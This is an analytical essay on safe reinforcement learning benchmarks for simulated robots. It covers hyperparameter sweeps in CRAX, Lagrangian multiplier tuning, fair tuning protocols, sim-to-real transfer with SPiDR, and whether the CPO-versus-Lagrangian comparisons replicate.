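Settings unrelated to safety can matter more than the multiplier. Tomilin and colleagues took the basic settings for CRAX from Brax, a simulation library whose developers had tuned them for unconstrained walking and running. They varied one setting at a time, with three seeds, on the easiest levels of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach. They used 300 million steps per run to test general reinforcement learning settings and 500 million to test settings that control how each method handles cost.

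Cost hardly changed across settings on the two Point tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, its PID variant and FOCOPS almost always finished within about 1.5 of the budget of 25. The largest exceptions both came from the PID variant, with a cost of 21.1 on Point Push in one setting and 28.3 on Point Goal in another. Failures were more common on Reacher Reach, where PPO-Lagrangian reached 32.0 in one setting. P3O was less dependable and reached 49.8 on Reacher Reach with a low learning rate.

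Return changed much more, as these results for Point Push show:

| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PID variant | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip lowered from 0.3 to 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | not used |
| Entropy bonus raised from 0.005 to 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| Entropy bonus removed | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| Learning rate doubled | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |

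A clip of 0.3 allows an action's probability to change by up to 30% before further change brings no extra gain, while a clip of 0.1 allows only 10%. The entropy bonus encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for keeping its actions varied.

Lowering the clip reverses the ranking on Point Push. In the main CRAX results, which use a clip of 0.3, FOCOPS ranked first on this task with a return of 64.3. With the lower clip, PPO-Lagrangian reached a return of 81.2 at a cost of 24.9. On Point Goal, the same change raised the returns of the three PPO-based methods from about 34 to 37, level with FOCOPS. Part of FOCOPS's lead therefore seems to come from a clip setting that lowered the other methods' returns, although Tomilin and colleagues describe FOCOPS as especially suited to navigation.

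Comparing a tuned PPO-Lagrangian with an untuned FOCOPS would be unfair. Loosening FOCOPS's own limit on policy updates raised its return on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2, with a cost of 24.0. This narrows the gap with PPO-Lagrangian from about 30 to about 10, although the FOCOPS runs were also longer. The higher entropy bonus greatly helped the other three methods but cut FOCOPS's return by 40%. Giving every method the same settings therefore favors some over others, even when a setting has the same name and purpose in each.

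Three seeds are enough to show an effect as large as the clip's. With the original settings, PPO-Lagrangian had returns of 25.3, 32.1 and 26.6 on Point Push in three separate experiments, so a return of 81 is far outside the usual variation. Smaller differences are harder to trust, especially on Reacher Reach. P3O's return there was 31.4 in the sweep and 98.6 in the main results, even though the listed settings and number of steps were the same. The other three methods also scored lower in the sweep, which suggests that the experiments differed in more than their seeds.

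### Does the multiplier's step size matter after all?

In the CRAX sweep, PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost within 0.5 of the budget on both Point tasks when the multiplier's step size rose from 3 to 10 or 30. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' 2022 study of safety-critical tasks, which found Lagrangian methods very sensitive to the same setting. They report that the multiplier's swings disturbed learning and that a larger step size could make performance dramatically worse. They advise a step size much smaller than the policy's learning rate, and used 0.00001 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy.

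The two sets of step sizes use different units. CRAX updates λ with the cost per step, so a step size of 3 in a 2,000-step episode corresponds to 0.0015 per unit of episodic cost. The sweep on Point Push therefore ran from 0.0015 to 0.015, a factor of ten, while Stooke and colleagues varied the step size by a factor of at least a thousand. CRAX episodes on Reacher Reach last only 200 steps, so the highest setting corresponds to 0.15. At that setting, the cost rose to 28.3 and the return fell from 56.8 to 40.6, although the doubts about the Reacher Reach sweep also apply to this result.

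The multiplier λ was also much harder to adjust correctly in Zhang and colleagues' setup than in CRAX. Their limit on discounted future cost was 0.1, so an update could lower λ by at most 0.1η, while the highest possible future cost, 100, would raise it by almost 100η. A brief overestimate of future cost can then take up to a thousand updates to undo. In CRAX, a cost of 225 on Point Push raises λ by only eight times the largest possible decrease. Zhang and colleagues also updated λ with a neural network's estimate of future cost instead of a measured cost, so errors in the estimate affected λ.

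The problem was worst in FAC (Feasible Actor-Critic), which uses a second network to predict a separate multiplier for each state. The paper that reported this problem proposes an algorithm with a fixed penalty weight, and its learning curves were almost identical for all sufficiently large weights. This supports removing the multiplier update on such tasks, though the comparison comes from the designers of the fixed-weight algorithm.

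Final cost is also a poor test of sensitivity to step size. Across a wide range of step sizes, the multiplier keeps changing until the average cost over many updates is close to the budget. An algorithm whose cost swings between 0 and 50 can average 25, particularly over several seeds whose swings happen at different times. The CRAX sweep doesn't report variation over time or cumulative violation for each step size, so it can't rule out the swings that Stooke and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues saw.

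I don't think the findings conflict. With a moderate cost budget, a Lagrangian method will usually reach about the right average cost across a tenfold range of step sizes. But it may get there slowly, let the cost fluctuate, earn different returns at different step sizes, or fail when the budget is near zero. Running the CRAX tasks with step sizes from 0.01 to 1,000 and recording the whole cost curve would test this directly.

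### What makes a tuning comparison fair?

In a fair comparison, researchers have a similar chance of finding good settings for every algorithm. New methods often have an advantage because their designers try many versions during development, then run older methods with a software library's defaults. CRAX mostly avoids this bias in its main results because the only method there that Tomilin and colleagues credit to their own earlier work is PPOCost, the simple baseline with a fixed weight on cost. Even so, the defaults favoured some methods.

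The simplest remedy is to give every method the same search budget, in both settings and runs. A wider search tends to raise the best score even when the settings make no real difference. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of 20 averages 1.87. If individual runs have a standard deviation of 10 and each setting gets three seeds, a method tuned over 20 settings would appear about 4 points better than an identical method tuned over five.

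Giving every method the same number of trials can still favour those with fewer hyperparameters, because the trials cover their possible settings more thoroughly. That seems reasonable to me, since anyone who adopts a method has to do the same search. Researchers should also search over combinations of settings. CRAX varied one setting at a time, so it doesn't show whether a low clip and a high entropy bonus would work even better together, or whether one makes the other unnecessary.

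In safe RL, the rule for choosing among settings matters as much as the size of the search. A common-sense rule is to pick the setting with the highest return among those whose cost is below the budget. The table shows the results of applying this rule to the general settings from the CRAX sweep on Point Push, first as stated and then with an allowance of one unit of cost. Costs are in brackets.

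| Method | Best return with cost below 25 | Best return with cost below 26 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81.2 (24.9) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PID variant | 75.3 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 9.8 (24.6) | 82.1 (25.9) |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 (24.2) | 50.3 (24.2) |

P3O goes from last to first. The strict rule selects the setting with no entropy bonus, which barely learned the task, because every other setting had a measured cost of 25.0 or more. Three seeds cannot measure cost precisely enough to justify this choice. Researchers could instead tune with a target slightly below the budget, or exclude only the settings clearly over budget and test the finalists with more seeds. Either way, they should fix the rule before seeing the results and state it in the paper.

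Researchers should use new seeds for the final results, for the same reason that they should test a chosen checkpoint on new episodes. In the example with 20 equally good settings, the winner's score on the tuning seeds would be about 11 points too high on average. Ten new runs of the winning setting would give an unbiased estimate. If the new runs are over budget, the researcher should report that instead of moving on to the runner-up, since testing settings until one passes brings the bias back.

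Researchers also have to decide whether to tune for each task separately. Separate tuning shows how well an algorithm can perform when an expert tunes it, while using the same settings for every task shows what a new user can expect. In CRAX, the two approaches would give similar results for PPO-Lagrangian, because a clip value of 0.1 improved its return on all three tasks in the sweep.

### Violations in the tuning runs

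Training-time measures such as cumulative violation describe a single run, but tuning can take dozens of runs. For PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push alone, the two CRAX sweeps took 42 runs and 14.4 billion steps, compared with 5 billion steps for the ten runs used for the main result.

In simulation, tuning runs use only computing time, and their violations do no physical harm. If the agent has to learn on a physical machine, violations during tuning can outweigh those in the final run. Suppose method A has a cumulative violation of 0.1 per run but needs a search over 20 settings with three seeds each, while method B has a cumulative violation of 0.3 and works with its default settings. Counting the 60 tuning runs and the final one, A's total is about 6.1, compared with 0.3 for B. The usual table would make A look three times safer because it reports only the final run.

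Some tuning runs will be much less safe than the final run, because a hyperparameter search includes bad settings by design. A study of learning on real systems should therefore report the total constraint cost of all runs, including discarded ones. It should also report how many settings failed, because an algorithm that is safe with only one setting in 20 is a poor choice for anyone who can't risk running the other 19.

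## What do the simulated test suites leave out?

An algorithm that meets its budget on every benchmark task has done so in a simplified world. Safety Gym's tasks are based on safety problems in robotics, but they simplify the robot's sensors, its body, and the harm it can do.

Hazards have no physical effect, so a robot that drives into one doesn't skid, sink or break a wheel. Sensing is also easier than in reality. A real lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off whatever is nearest, while Safety Gym's default "pseudo-lidar" calculates how close each object is from a list of objects in the scene. Each sensor detects only one kind of object, so the robot never has to work out whether an object is a hazard or a goal. In Safety-Gymnasium, the rays also pass through objects, so a pillar can't hide a vase behind it (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025, *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained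 Reinforcement Learning Agents*). Ray and colleagues also offer a ray-traced lidar, but they made the pseudo-lidar the default because it is simpler and behaves better for some types of object.

Safety Gym's four-legged robot, Doggo, is designed so that it should stay upright even if its actions are random. A physical walking robot would probably fall many times during early exploration, and each fall could damage it.

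The default cost of 1 per unsafe step ignores severity, but some of the costs in CRAX account for it. For a round hazard in the CRAX Goal task, the cost rises steadily from zero at the edge to its full value at the centre. In Pathway, it rises with the square of the depth, so a robot's foot halfway to the centre incurs a quarter of the maximum cost. These curves still reflect a designer's choice, not measured damage. CRAX also ignores some contact. In its Push task, only the robot can incur a cost, and the block passes freely through hazards. A hospital robot pushing a trolley would need a cost for the trolley too.

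### Harms that a benchmark rarely contains

In most of these suites, an unconstrained agent does something unsafe many times per episode, whereas serious accidents in the real world are usually much rarer. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 2,000 chance per episode of an accident as bad as 10,000 unsafe steps. Its expected cost is 5, well within a limit of 25, and there is a 94% chance that 128 test episodes would contain no accident. A Point robot's full training run in Safety Gym lasts 10,000 episodes and would include about five such accidents, which may be too few even for an algorithm that learns well from thousands of unsafe events.

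Harm in these suites is also easy to undo. After hitting a vase, a Safety Gym robot continues its task, and the next episode starts with everything intact. For most of the walking robots in CRAX, a fall ends the episode, which is more realistic but can distort the total cost. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.1 per step would reach 100 over 1,000 steps, but only 20 if it fell at step 200. Unless falling has its own cost, as it does in Pathway, the robot that falls gets a better safety score than the one that stays upright.

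Some researchers define a safe agent as one that never enters a state it can't return from. Ray and colleagues reject this as a general definition because it also rules out good actions that are irreversible, such as a robot cutting wood to size.

Delayed harm is another gap. A Safety Gym robot incurs the cost on the same step as the unsafe contact, so the responsible action is easy to identify. Motor wear or a skipped service may cause trouble only much later. Discounting makes this worse because a cost hundreds of steps away counts for almost nothing, so the algorithm has little reason to avoid the action that caused it. SafeOR-Gym's maintenance and stock-ordering tasks come closer to this kind of problem. Ramanujam and colleagues found that existing safe RL algorithms could handle some tasks in the suite, but that other tasks exposed fundamental limitations.

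Real systems usually have several safety requirements. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, but Ray and colleagues combined them into a single constraint for their experiments. Suppose a designer would accept 24 unsafe steps involving vases per episode but only 1 involving moving obstacles. A combined limit of 25 would pass a policy that spends 20 steps in contact with moving obstacles and never touches a vase. Because Safety Gym already reports the costs separately, researchers would only have to set a limit for each one and report each result.

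The cost signal is perfect in a simulator, but on a real machine sensors have to detect unsafe events, and they are sometimes wrong. If a sensor misses 20% of unsafe steps, an agent with a measured cost of 25 has a true cost of about 31. If it gives a false alarm on 2% of safe steps, false alarms use up about 20 units of the 25-unit limit in a 1,000-step episode, and the agent has to be far more cautious than the designer intended.

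A cost function can also omit something important. The easier level of Safety Gym's Goal task includes one vase that the robot can hit without penalty, so a policy with zero cost may still break it. Critics of constrained RL argue that writing cost functions by hand only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with rewards. They also expect a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" to carry over between tasks more easily than a reward does. The standard suites test neither claim, because they supply the correct cost.

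People are the hardest part to simulate. A robot can avoid Safety Gym's gremlins, which are moving obstacles, mainly by staying out of their path. A person might step aside for a robot, or walk in front of it because they expect it to stop, so the robot's behaviour changes the danger. GUARD's moving hazards and the traffic in the driving simulator MetaDrive cover part of this gap. With simulated traffic, however, a driving policy's measured safety depends on how realistically the other vehicles behave, which adds a source of error.

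### Learning from camera images

Most published results come from agents that receive a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, speeds and lidar readings, but many real robots rely on cameras. To test how much this matters, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on CRAX with 64 × 64-pixel colour images, using either a camera mounted on the robot or an external one. They ran ten seeds for each method on the easiest level of each task.

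On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images. Even unconstrained PPO failed, so the safety constraint can't be the only obstacle. These five tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether constraints are harder to satisfy with a camera, just as a task with a non-binding budget provides little evidence about how well an algorithm controls cost.

The other three tasks, Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, are more informative. Every method earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with the usual numerical observations, and less still with the outside camera, with which no method learned to push the block. Results also varied more between seeds. The constrained methods gave up reward but stayed within the budget less reliably, particularly with the outside camera.

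An agent that relies on camera images can still meet its constraint. In *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), an agent learned to swing up a pole attached to a cart from three consecutive greyscale images. It stayed within its budget even when the test physics differed from the training physics. The task is much simpler than most in CRAX, and the training cost was calculated with help from the simulator's exact record of the cart and pole, which the agent did not see. Such a record is available for any simulated task, so it could help on the harder ones too.

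HASARD, an earlier suite, gives agents camera input from the engine of a first-person shooter game. It tests vision in more varied scenes than CRAX, but the engine doesn't model a robot's joints and motors the way a physics simulator does.

### Testing a policy under changed conditions

Safety Gym draws its training and test layouts at random from the same distribution, and the robot's mass, motors and sensors never change. A real robot's load varies, its tyres wear and its sensors drift.

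To test whether a policy stays safe when conditions change, researchers can train it as usual, freeze it, change one feature of the simulator and measure the cost again with the same budget. They can change the physics. If a robot learned to start braking 10 cm from a hazard and now needs 20 cm to stop, it ends up 10 cm inside the hazard. They can also add sensor error. If a policy passes hazards at a measured distance of 4 cm and the lidar overstates every distance by 6 cm, the robot drives 2 cm inside the edge while the lidar still shows 4 cm of clearance. Layouts can change as well, for instance by training on Level 1 and testing on Level 2, which has more hazards. Safe-Control-Gym, a suite for testing both controllers and learning agents, can apply disturbances to the system under control.

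Ray and colleagues proposed two related tests, in which the agent keeps learning after the change. The first changes the safety requirements but not the task, and measures how quickly the agent adapts. The second changes only the task, and the agent may forget how to be safe while it learns the new one. Knight and Achiam took up the idea soon afterwards in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained a camera-based agent to avoid obstacles where mistakes mattered little, then moved it to a more complex and dangerous environment.

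Zubia and colleagues measured how much changes in physics can harm a constrained agent's performance. They used a Point robot in three simulated environments of increasing difficulty, with cost budgets of 5, 8 and 25. The robot had no task and earned reward for moving around. They then tested it on all 64 combinations of eight mass values and eight friction values, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original.

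Some agents were trained with noisy actions to make them more robust. During training, the robot carried out a weighted mixture of the policy's chosen action and random noise, with weight α on the noise. The table compares agents trained without noise to agents trained with α = 0.29. "Worst" is the expected cost under the most harmful combination of mass and friction.

| Environment | Budget | No noise, worst | No noise, average | α = 0.29, worst | α = 0.29, average |
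|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 316.7 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 hazards | 8 | 862.6 | 268.6 | 95.7 | 18.1 |
| 8 hazards, 8 vases | 25 | 536.9 | 89.3 | 859.0 | 168.2 |

Most of the agents in the study were safe at the end of training under the original physics. With different mass and friction, the agents trained without noise went far over budget in all three environments, even on average. Adding noise during training solved the problem in the simplest environment and reduced it in the second, but in the third, the agent trained with noise did worse than the one trained without it.

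Zubia and colleagues conclude that disturbing the actions generally lowers the worst-case cost, and their results partly support this. They tested random noise and an opponent that learned to choose harmful disturbances, each at six strengths in three environments. Of the 36 disturbed agents, 27 had a lower worst-case cost than the undisturbed one. But only two stayed within budget in the worst case, both in the environment with a single hazard.

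They trained only one agent per setting and warn that their results can't show which noise level is best. In the simplest environment, the worst-case cost at neighbouring noise levels was 780.8 (α = 0.17), 2.3 (α = 0.23) and 134.5 (α = 0.35). Variation between training runs could easily cause jumps of this size, so robustness tests need several seeds as much as other comparisons do.

Taking the worst of many conditions also biases the measured cost upward. Suppose a policy's true cost is 20 under all 64 combinations, and each measurement has a standard error of 3. The highest measurement will be about 27 on average, which is over a budget of 25. Zubia and colleagues reduce this bias by also reporting the average over the worst 10% of conditions. Another remedy is to find the worst condition with one set of episodes and measure its cost with a new set.

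A robust policy is not always useful for guiding another agent's training. In the second part of their study, Zubia and colleagues used the trained agent as a guide for a student learning to reach a goal. The student chose its own actions until it incurred a cost, and then the guide took over for the rest of the episode. They measured how much each guide changed the cost of the student's first round of training, compared with learning from scratch.

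In the simplest environment, the guide trained with α = 0.29 had a worst-case cost of 3.2 when acting alone, while the guide trained with α = 0.06 had a worst-case cost of 843.2. But with students that chose actions deterministically, the two guides reduced the first-round cost by almost the same amount in the worst case, 63% and 60% respectively. A guide that can keep itself safe may still be unable to rescue a student from a position the guide would never have reached itself.

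A harder test made the robot 50% heavier, halved the friction, and compared two guides from the five-hazard environment, one trained under random noise and one without it. With the noise-trained guide, the student was close to fully safe from the start of its training, and its early return was much higher than with the other guide. The results are encouraging, but the study's "real world" is another version of the same simulator.

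### From the simulator to a physical robot

Domain randomisation, the most common way to prepare a policy for a real robot, trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. The usual constraint applies to the average cost over these versions. Suppose a car has a cost of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 70 in five versions with progressively less grip. The average is 24, so the policy meets a budget of 25, but its cost would be 70 on a real road as slippery as the fifth version.

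As and colleagues derive a limit on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one. In simplified form,

$$C_{\text{real}} \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where both costs are discounted, D is the typical distance between the next state that the simulator predicts and the one that really follows, and L is the most that future cost can change per unit of distance. Take γ = 0.99 and suppose that L is 10 per metre. A prediction error of only 1 cm per step then allows the real cost to be 9.9 higher. The discounted equivalent of the usual budget of 25 is only about 2.5, so an error too small to notice in a video could permit a large violation.

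Nobody knows D before testing the robot, so their method, SPiDR, estimates it from disagreement between simulators. At every step, several versions of the simulator predict the next state, and the training cost increases by the variance of their predictions times λ, which here is a fixed weight on uncertainty, not a Lagrange multiplier. The agent learns to avoid situations where small differences in physics lead to very different outcomes, such as when a four-legged robot is about to stumble.

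Yarden As and colleagues first tested SPiDR by moving policies between simulators. In one task, they trained a race car with a simplified steering model and tested it with a more realistic one that included tyre forces and motor behaviour. SPiDR was the only method that met the constraint. It also met its constraint on the other five tasks, a record that neither ordinary training nor domain randomisation matched. When they widened the domain randomisation range of one of the car's throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policy still broke its constraint in the test.

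The SPiDR paper tested policies on two physical robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, without further training, so each policy's cost in simulation could be compared directly with its cost on hardware. On both robots, policies trained with domain randomisation satisfied the constraint in simulation but violated it by a wide margin in reality. Policies trained with SPiDR satisfied it in both. Repeating the Go1 experiment with PPO instead of SAC produced the same pattern.

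Making the policies safer did not reduce reward much in these experiments. On the Go1, return fell by a similar amount for both methods from the simulator to the robot. On the car, SPiDR got more reward than domain randomisation, because the faster policies often overshot the target. If a simulator models braking incorrectly, the tradeoff measured in it can also be wrong, since driving faster may raise reward in simulation but lower it on a real track.

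Each car policy had only five trials and each Go1 policy only ten. Even if a policy violates its limit in none of them, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 45% after five trials and 26% after ten. The large violations under domain randomisation are convincing evidence that passing a simulated test can be misleading, but the evidence that SPiDR is reliably safe is much weaker.

SPiDR also relied on tests on real robots to choose λ. As and colleagues started with a high value and lowered it until the measured cost was close to the budget. The first policy they ran was already safe, and they used the later tests to recover reward. But the method's safety proof holds only if λ is large enough and, among other assumptions, the real physics is close to the simulated range. An engineer who starts with too low a value will discover this when the robot violates the constraint.

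In trials on the Go1 by As and colleagues, SPiDR completed every trial, while RAMU, another method designed for uncertain physics, followed commands in 12% of its trials and fell in the rest. RAMU used its default settings, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

Other researchers avoid relying entirely on the original simulator, and As and colleagues describe two such approaches. One trains a collection of policies in simulation and uses data from the real robot to choose among them safely. The other adds a round of training in a more accurate simulator before deployment. Both were tested on real robots. They need more data or computing time than SPiDR, but they give engineers a chance to discover the simulator's errors before committing to a policy.

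### What simple suites are good for

The strongest argument for simple suites is that most experiments in this field would be impossible without them. To study seed variation, Tomilin and colleagues needed 160 runs of 500 million steps each on Point Goal alone. The simulated robot acts every 0.008 seconds, so a physical one would need about 46 days per run, or 20 years for all 160. Researchers can't run that many seeds on hardware, or repeat a run with the same layouts and starting conditions.

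Failure is harmless in a simulator, so researchers can train unconstrained baselines, try bad settings and let an agent crash thousands of times to see what it learns. But making a simulator faster can make it less realistic. The version of the MuJoCo physics engine that CRAX runs on graphics processors doesn't support some types of collision, which limits the situations it can represent.

A simple benchmark can help identify the cause of a failure. In Safety Gym, the Lagrangian methods that struggled with the Doggo robot found policies for the Point robot that met the constraint and still earned a reasonable return on several tasks. Because both robots face the same goals and hazards, the results suggest that the difficulty is learning to walk under a constraint, not finding a way around hazards. A more realistic benchmark that changed the robot, sensors and surroundings together could not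 separate these explanations.

The suites are therefore well suited to studying how an algorithm works, such as whether a change to the multiplier's update reduces swings in cost. They can also rule algorithms out. If a method can't control its average cost when moving in circles on a flat floor, with exact sensors and a perfect cost signal, an engineer has little reason to expect it to do better in a factory.

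Success in simulation carries over less well. A cost of 20 in Point Goal doesn't predict how often a delivery robot will hit someone, and a policy that passes in one simulator may fail when the robot's mass changes by half. The ranking of two algorithms could also change if one earns its extra reward by driving close to hazards and relying on the simulator's exact physics. Testing the leading methods over a range of masses, frictions and sensor errors would reveal many such cases before anyone builds a robot. With a simulator as fast as CRAX, 64 extra sets of test episodes take far less computing time than one extra training run.

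## Do published comparisons hold up when they are repeated?

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues reported that CPO kept agents within a cost limit more reliably than a Lagrangian method did. Two years later, Ray and colleagues ran both types of algorithm on Safety Gym and found the opposite. Joshua Achiam worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with CPO probably doesn't explain the difference.

### The CPO reversal

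The 2017 experiments used two types of task. In Circle, the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a safe area narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. Achiam and colleagues compared the methods' cost curves by eye. They also trained a failure predictor, a model that estimates how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state soon, and added its output to the cost.

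Ray and colleagues left out the predictor, which creates a safety margin by adding a positive number to the cost. If the predictor adds an average of 5 per episode, an algorithm that holds the total at 25 has a true cost of 20.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei also changed the tasks and the measure. They used Safety Gym's random layouts and measured average cost at the end of training, with a budget of 25 and three seeds per task. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the results don't show the best any algorithm can do. CPO's final cost above the budget was 59% of unconstrained PPO's, compared with 2% for TRPO-Lagrangian.

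Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors, and infer that their tasks are harder than those on which CPO had been successful before. Lagrangian methods make approximation errors too, but mostly met the constraint anyway. A simple model suggests why. Suppose CPO chooses each update so that its predicted cost equals the budget d, but the true cost always comes out higher than predicted by e. If C_k is the cost before an update, the cost afterwards is

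$$C_{k+1} = C_k + (d - C_k) + e = d + e.$$

With e = 10, the cost stays at 35 however long training lasts, because CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at every update and never corrects for its low predictions. A Lagrangian algorithm keeps raising λ while the average cost is 35, so it eventually removes the excess cost caused by a constant error.

The missing predictor could explain the reversal just as well. In this model, a predictor that added 10 to the cost would cancel the error exactly. Running CPO with the predictor on Safety Gym would have distinguished the two explanations, but Ray and colleagues report no such runs.

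### How CPO did in later benchmarks

Two later libraries include results for CPO on navigation tasks and velocity tasks, which impose a speed limit. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of a widely used safe RL library, gives results after 10 million steps. Ji and colleagues tested the algorithms in their own library, SafePO, on a larger set of navigation tasks. The table counts the tasks on which each algorithm's average cost was within the budget of 25.

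| Benchmark | Tasks | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe, navigation | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| SafePO, navigation | 20 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| OmniSafe, velocity | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| SafePO, velocity | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

CPO met the budget on every velocity task in both libraries, which neither Lagrangian method did. This fits Ray and colleagues' suggestion that CPO's success depends on the task. Velocity tasks have no random layouts, so a batch of episodes probably gives a better estimate of how an update will change the cost.

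On SafePO's 20 navigation tasks, CPO did no worse than TRPO-Lagrangian at meeting the budget, and their average costs were close, at 1.32 times the budget for CPO and 1.23 times for TRPO-Lagrangian. Ji and colleagues provide the clearest support for the 2019 result, in a narrower test. They ran both algorithms from three code libraries on the easier Goal and Button tasks with the Point and Car robots. In all 12 comparisons, CPO was over budget and had a higher cost than TRPO-Lagrangian.

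CPO usually exceeded its cost budget, but the size of the excess varied widely. On the Car robot's Button task, its cost was 1.75 times the budget in SafePO and 3.65 times in Safety Starter Agents, the code OpenAI released alongside Safety Gym.

CPO also lost its reward advantage over TRPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe. On Safety Gym's Point and Car tasks, CPO averaged about 90% of PPO's return, while TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 47%. On OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks, which use the same two robots but leave out Push, CPO averaged 27% and TRPO-Lagrangian 28%. CPO took more risk than TRPO-Lagrangian in both benchmarks, but it earned more reward only in the 2019 Safety Gym results.

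These two libraries' results are not fully independent, because their development teams overlap. On Humanoid Velocity, TRPO-Lagrangian reaches 2.38 times the budget in both. OmniSafe's standard deviation for that result is nearly five times the budget, so the match may mean that the benchmarks share some runs.

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, a recent driving study, the ranking of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian changed with the PPO-Lagrangian configuration. The study includes FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a race car follows a walled track. On the hardest level, CPO finished training with an average cost of 36.1, while PPO-Lagrangian finished at 55.8 in one configuration and 20.9 in another. The two configurations differed in the number of policy updates per batch, the starting multiplier and the seeds. The first result supports the 2017 paper's ranking, and the second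 supports the 2019 paper's. However, the 20.9 comes from only two runs, and none of the evaluated policies completed even one stage of the track, so neither ranking is strong evidence about safe driving.

### One algorithm on one task

One of the most common tests in the field is to run PPO-Lagrangian on the easiest constrained Goal task with the Point robot, usually called PointGoal1. Ray and colleagues published their result only as learning curves, from three seeds and 10 million steps. The table gives later results, all with a cost budget of 25. Ji and colleagues divide return by PPO's return and cost by the budget, so the costs in the first two rows are their figures multiplied by 25.

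| Code | Suite | Return | Cost | Steps | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO, run by Ji and colleagues | Safety-Gymnasium | 47% of PPO's | 37.5 | not given with the result | at least 3 |
| Safety Starter Agents, run by Ji and colleagues | Safety-Gymnasium | 66% of PPO's | 19.3 | not given with the result | at least 3 |
| OmniSafe | Safety-Gymnasium | 13.0 (51% of PPO's) | 25.8 | 10 million | 5 in the published script |
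| CRAX, main results of Tomilin and colleagues | CRAX | 34.3 | 24.9 | 500 million | 10 |
| CRAX, tuning sweep of Tomilin and colleagues | CRAX | 33.9 | 23.8 | 300 million | 3 |

CRAX's returns are more than twice OmniSafe's mainly because the task is different. CRAX's Point Goal has more goals and denser hazards of mixed shapes and sizes inside a walled arena. Tomilin and colleagues state that its scores are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium numbers. Their agents also trained for up to 50 times as long, which gave the multiplier more time to bring costs close to the budget.

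In the other three rows, the suite and the budget are the same, but the cost ranges from 19.3 to 37.5. The SafePO version fails its constraint and earns less reward than the Safety Starter Agents version, which passes. Differences in the code could explain this, but so could noise. OmniSafe reports a standard deviation of 35 for this cost. If that is the spread between single episodes, and each of Ji and colleagues' figures averages 30 episodes, the standard error of the difference between two figures is 9. The gap of 18 is then only two standard errors, and this doesn't account for variation between training runs.

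The meaning of that 35 is uncertain. On PointGoal1, OmniSafe reports a standard deviation of 35.6 for the cost of unconstrained PPO but 11.3 for TRPO, although their average costs are similar. Averages of ten episodes vary about a third as much as single episodes, so the PPO figure may describe single episodes and the TRPO figure ten-episode averages.

TRPO-Lagrangian's results on the same task agree much better than PPO-Lagrangian's, so some results on this task can be repeated. Its cost was 22.8 in SafePO, 23.5 in Safety Starter Agents and 23.0 in OmniSafe, and its return in these three was 65% to 73% of PPO's. In a fourth library, RL-Safety-Algorithms, its cost was 18 but its return was only 33% of PPO's.

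Dividing by PPO's return can itself create disagreements, because that return also differs between libraries. On Swimmer Velocity, PPO's average return was 113 in OmniSafe, 38 in Tianshou and 274 in Stable-Baselines3. An agent with a return of 65 would score 0.58, 1.71 or 0.24, depending on which of these returns the researcher divides by.

### The same task in two suites

Tomilin and colleagues checked CRAX against Safety-Gymnasium on Ant Velocity, in which a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed of 2.62. They chose it because a standard robot model and one speed limit define the whole task. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on both versions, with ten seeds, 2 million steps and a budget of 25. To put returns on the same scale, they turned off CRAX's reward scaling and fixed the episode length at 1,000 steps.

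Other differences remained. The two physics engines calculate contacts differently, and the two versions of PPO-Lagrangian have different network sizes and optimiser settings. CRAX also maps each action smoothly into the allowed range, while the Safety-Gymnasium version, which uses OmniSafe's code, samples actions of any size, which the simulator then clips to that range.

The CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium versions both reached a return of about 3,000, with costs that fluctuated around the budget. CRAX reached that return after about 1 million steps and Safety-Gymnasium after about 1.9 million, and CRAX exceeded the budget by less. Returns started at about −10 in CRAX and −175 in Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this initial gap to the reward's penalty for large actions, which is applied before the simulator clips them.

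This is good evidence that the CRAX version has no gross errors. It is weaker evidence that CRAX would rank algorithms the same way as Safety-Gymnasium, because the experiment included only one algorithm. The speed limit also restricts the return a compliant agent can achieve, so similar final returns are to be expected. Measures of training efficiency or cumulative violation would have differed between the two suites. Running CRAX's version of PPO-Lagrangian on Safety-Gymnasium would show how much of that difference comes from the simulator.

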